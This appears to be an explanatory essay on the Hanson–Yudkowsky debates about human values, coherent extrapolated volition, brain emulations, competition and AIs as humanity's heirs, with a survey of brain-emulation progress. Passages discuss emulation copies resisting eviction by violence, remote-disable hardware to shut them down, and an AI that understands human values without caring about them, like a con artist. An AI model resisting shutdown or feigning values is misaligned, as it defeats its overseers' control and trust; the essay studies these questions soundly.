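Many kinds of mind would find it useful to try new things, since that is how they learn, but getting tired of a favorite is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans. If someone had 10,000 dinners left in a town with 100 restaurants, and their tastes never changed, they could try each restaurant once and then eat at the best one 9,900 more times. Most people would be sick of the place within a month.

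Hanson disagreed in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a comment thread on the essay. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky replied that it looks lucky only because we judge evolution's results by the values evolution gave us. This answer is consistent, but it gives a mind with different values no reason to prefer ours.

Another commenter compared human values to the roughly 8,000 features that the chess computer Deep Blue used to evaluate positions. If its engineers had lost the list, they could have built an equally good one as long as they remembered that the goal was to win. The commenter suggested that human values might be replaceable in the same way. Someone replied that if Deep Blue had loved the features for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for Deep Blue.

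This answer seems right. Evolution's nearest equivalent to winning at chess was leaving descendants. A mind rebuilt only to leave descendants might have no interest in music and value friends only when they were useful.

Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from text. They can explain, for example, why the diner would get sick of the restaurant. Finding out what people value therefore looks easier than it did in 2009. But an AI can know about a value without acting on it, and Yudkowsky's essay is about the values that guide an AI's actions.

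### Which customs would survive

Yudkowsky was sure that something about the future would horrify people today, however well things went. He pointed out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Our descendants might likewise recoil from our sending children to school or keeping chimpanzees in cages, and they might abandon private property.

His steps suggest that people who knew more would give up customs that depend on a factual mistake, such as draining blood to cure a fever. A rain dance might survive, because people can enjoy dancing without expecting rain. A feud between two families probably wouldn't last if the members wished they could stop hating each other.

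The fate of traditions that few people share is harder to predict. Suppose 500 people want their grandchildren to speak their language. They are about one in every 16 million people, so their wish would hardly count as humanity's. But most people would probably support a general rule that lets communities keep their languages.

A minority whose customs offended everyone else would be in more danger. Yudkowsky accepted that 80 percent of extrapolated humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

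*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who studies Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The scientist wants to know whether a large random grid could end up with every cell off. If you taught the hunter-gatherer everything the scientist knows, he might lose interest in becoming chief. But you might just have given him the scientist's interests rather than discovered what he really wanted.

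Fred's diamond avoids this problem because he wanted the diamond all along and was only mistaken about the box. Many traditions are more like the hunter's ambition. A shepherd who learned astrophysics might stop caring about sheepdog trials, even though nothing in astrophysics shows that they are a waste of time. Yudkowsky proposed measuring a result's "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now, but left open exactly how far the AI should extrapolate.

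### Still somebody's choice

In 2008 Hanson objected that this plan would still impose its makers' choice on everyone else. He compared the makers to a man who, instead of loving Suzy, loves whichever woman a panel of judges selects for him. The man's love is less direct, but it is still his own.

Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to be fair. He argued that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares is acting on his own values, but is not doing the same thing as someone who grabs the whole pie. He said Hanson's reasoning would make George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

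The pie comparison is less convincing if one of the guests never agreed to let him cut the pie. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this point in 2004, when he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." For example, the programmers would have to choose whose minds to include and how to combine their wishes.

To keep such choices fair, he imagined advising al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. They would never agree to adopt his values, but they might agree not to trust their own current opinions and to include the rest of the world in the extrapolation. He thought he should follow the same advice.

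In the post "Not Taking Over the World", Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if someone gave him unlimited power. Doing nothing would be a choice too, because the sick would stay sick when he could have cured them. He also couldn't claim that he had been forced to control his enemies, since nothing can force someone with unlimited power to act.

Hanson answered by imagining a dozen people standing around a ring of power on a pedestal. If they couldn't make a deal and somebody was about to grab the ring, he would take it himself, provided he thought he would use it better. He accepted that the others might kill him first. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and ask for advice. When Yudkowsky asked what he would advise someone else to do, Hanson recommended making no sudden moves.

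Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less on this question than they seemed to. Hanson said he approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans and mainly objected to people overestimating the chance of needing one. His own plan for the ring, to think hard and consult others before acting, resembles a small version of extrapolated volition. But the other people around the pedestal would still have to trust whoever held the ring to listen to them.

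### Emulations as heirs

On Hanson's path, nobody has to calculate what people value. An emulation of a nurse would start out with her memories, her sense of humor and her affection for her children. If engineers later moved the contents of such minds into new architectures, the resulting AIs would inherit some of this.

But the values could change after emulation. In "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", Hanson describes an economy in which emulations might come to be only mildly upset at dying. A company trains one emulation at great expense and makes millions of cheap copies, which earn barely enough to pay for their hardware. When their training becomes obsolete, the company evicts them.

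Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, doubted that the copies would accept eviction peacefully. He imagined millions of copies of a worker called Alice who knew that Google was about to evict them all. They might resort to violence, or look for allies among other emulations who expected the same treatment. He argued that if the owners had enough control to prevent this, someone could use the same methods to create a singleton.

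Hanson answered that people with ordinary personalities have tolerated slavery and mass starvation in poor societies, most of which weren't totalitarian. He suggested using hardware that lenders could disable remotely, or letting other copies of the same mind decide when to shut one down. Companies might also have to promise the copies a retirement, perhaps an endless one in a cheap, slow virtual world. But he expected societies that could avoid this promise to have a competitive advantage.

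Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether there was any change of values he would consider a disaster, and added that a future in which almost nobody shares your values should normally look almost worthless to you. Hanson's example of the mildly upset emulations doesn't really answer this, because he was willing to accept that change.

It is also less comforting than it sounds. An emulation might be calm about dying because its copies will carry on with the same memories and projects, or because employers stopped copying emulations that minded dying.

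### What competition could remove

Competition can wear away something everybody likes, even if nobody decides to get rid of it. Suppose two societies of emulations start out equally rich. One grows by 10 percent a year. The other grows by 9 percent because it spends a little more on music and retirement. After 100 years, the second society has 29 percent of the world's wealth. After 1,000 years, it has about one part in 9,000.

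Bostrom made a more general version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined uploaded minds gradually replacing parts of themselves with more efficient standard modules until none of them was conscious. The economy could then keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it. He also suggested that humor, love, art and dancing might have survived only because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that minds that reproduced by copying files might do better without them.

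Hanson's best defense is that a shrinking share of a growing economy can still be large. After 100 years, the music-loving society would be more than 5,000 times richer than at the start. If its neighbors respected its property, it could have more orchestras than ever. He expected the "ancients" to survive at the margins of his future in the same way. But growth can't continue forever on a finite planet, and once land and energy ran out, a richer neighbor might want the music-loving society's share.

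One commenter on *Value is Fragile* was more hopeful about competition, and thought a slightly wrong goal would probably produce a dull universe only if a singleton could pursue it unopposed. Bostrom thought the lasting solution to harmful competition was a singleton, which could regulate or tax whatever was driving out the things people cared about. That would help only if the singleton valued those things too.

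### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. To emulate a brain, researchers need to record its activity, map its wiring, and build a model that produces the same behavior through the same internal processes.

They have made most progress with small animals, as the figures in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report's online summary, show:

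| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Complete |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimeter out of more than 400 |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimeter out of more than a million |

Recording is further behind. Scientists have not yet recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal. They have recorded about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in roundworms.

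In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model can't form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections in response to experience. An emulated person with the same limitation couldn't learn a new job or remember a conversation, so she would be of no use in Hanson's economy.

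The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that paying people to check the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better AI could therefore make emulation much cheaper by taking over the checking.

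Raw computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 operations a second. A data center with a million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could in theory provide 100 times that, though moving data between the chips would slow it down.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. Some researchers plan to model the brain before a complete wiring map exists. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* described a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and reported doubts about whether it would be feasible or useful.

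Hanson's order of events has therefore turned out wrong so far, because AIs came before emulations and got their human content from text.

### AIs as descendants

Language models may already be humanity's heirs in some sense. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children" in 1988. Hanson took a similar view in his 2023 essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, arguing that people should think of advanced AIs as descendants, and that our biological descendants' values would also drift away from ours. A parent in 1800 had no guarantee that her great-great-grandchildren would share her religion, but most people wouldn't say she should have prevented them from being born.

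The three kinds of heir would inherit different parts of Hanson's three layers:

| Heir | Biological | Mental | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Mostly left behind | Copied from a person | Whatever that person knows |
| Language model | Descriptions only | Whatever shows in people's writing | A huge amount of text |
| AI guided by extrapolated volition | Whatever people would want to keep | Studied in detail | Whatever people would want to keep |

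Zanichelli and colleagues give an example of why text may not be a substitute for a mind. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style and opinions very well. But if you asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain could look for the memory itself, or report that it had none.

A diary doesn't hold enough information. Someone who wrote 500 words a day for 60 years would produce about 11 million words, or 66 megabytes. The earlier, rather high estimate for a record of her synapses was 10^15 bytes, about 15 million times as much. A model trained on millions of diaries can learn a lot about people in general, but other people's diaries won't contain the memories missing from hers.

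Yudkowsky's argument about fragile values raises a different problem. A child usually inherits the ability to get bored and to love people, and also hears boredom and love described. A language model certainly gets the descriptions, but it could understand what people care about without caring about it too, as a con artist does. Human text also includes plenty of advice for con artists. Developers therefore train models further to behave well, so what the models inherit depends on a company's choices as well as on the culture they learned from.

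Hanson has lately become more worried about how humans pass on their culture. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that cultures used to stay healthy because there were many of them, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Now the world's cultures are merging, and peace and wealth protect them from the consequences of bad customs, so values can drift in ways that make a society less able to sustain itself. He points to falling birth rates, and thinks small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, could eventually replace the mainstream.

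This answers Yudkowsky's old question better than the emulations did. Hanson can accept descendants with strange values, but he is troubled by values that leave a civilization with few descendants.

Birth rates may be weak evidence of drift, however, because people also have fewer children when they can get contraception and expect their children to survive. Bostrom's argument is another reason to be wary of more competition between cultures. Competition would remove customs that make a society shrink, but it would also remove harmless ones that take time away from work or raising children. Amish communities keep their German dialect and barn raisings, but if they came to make up most of humanity, they might not keep opera.
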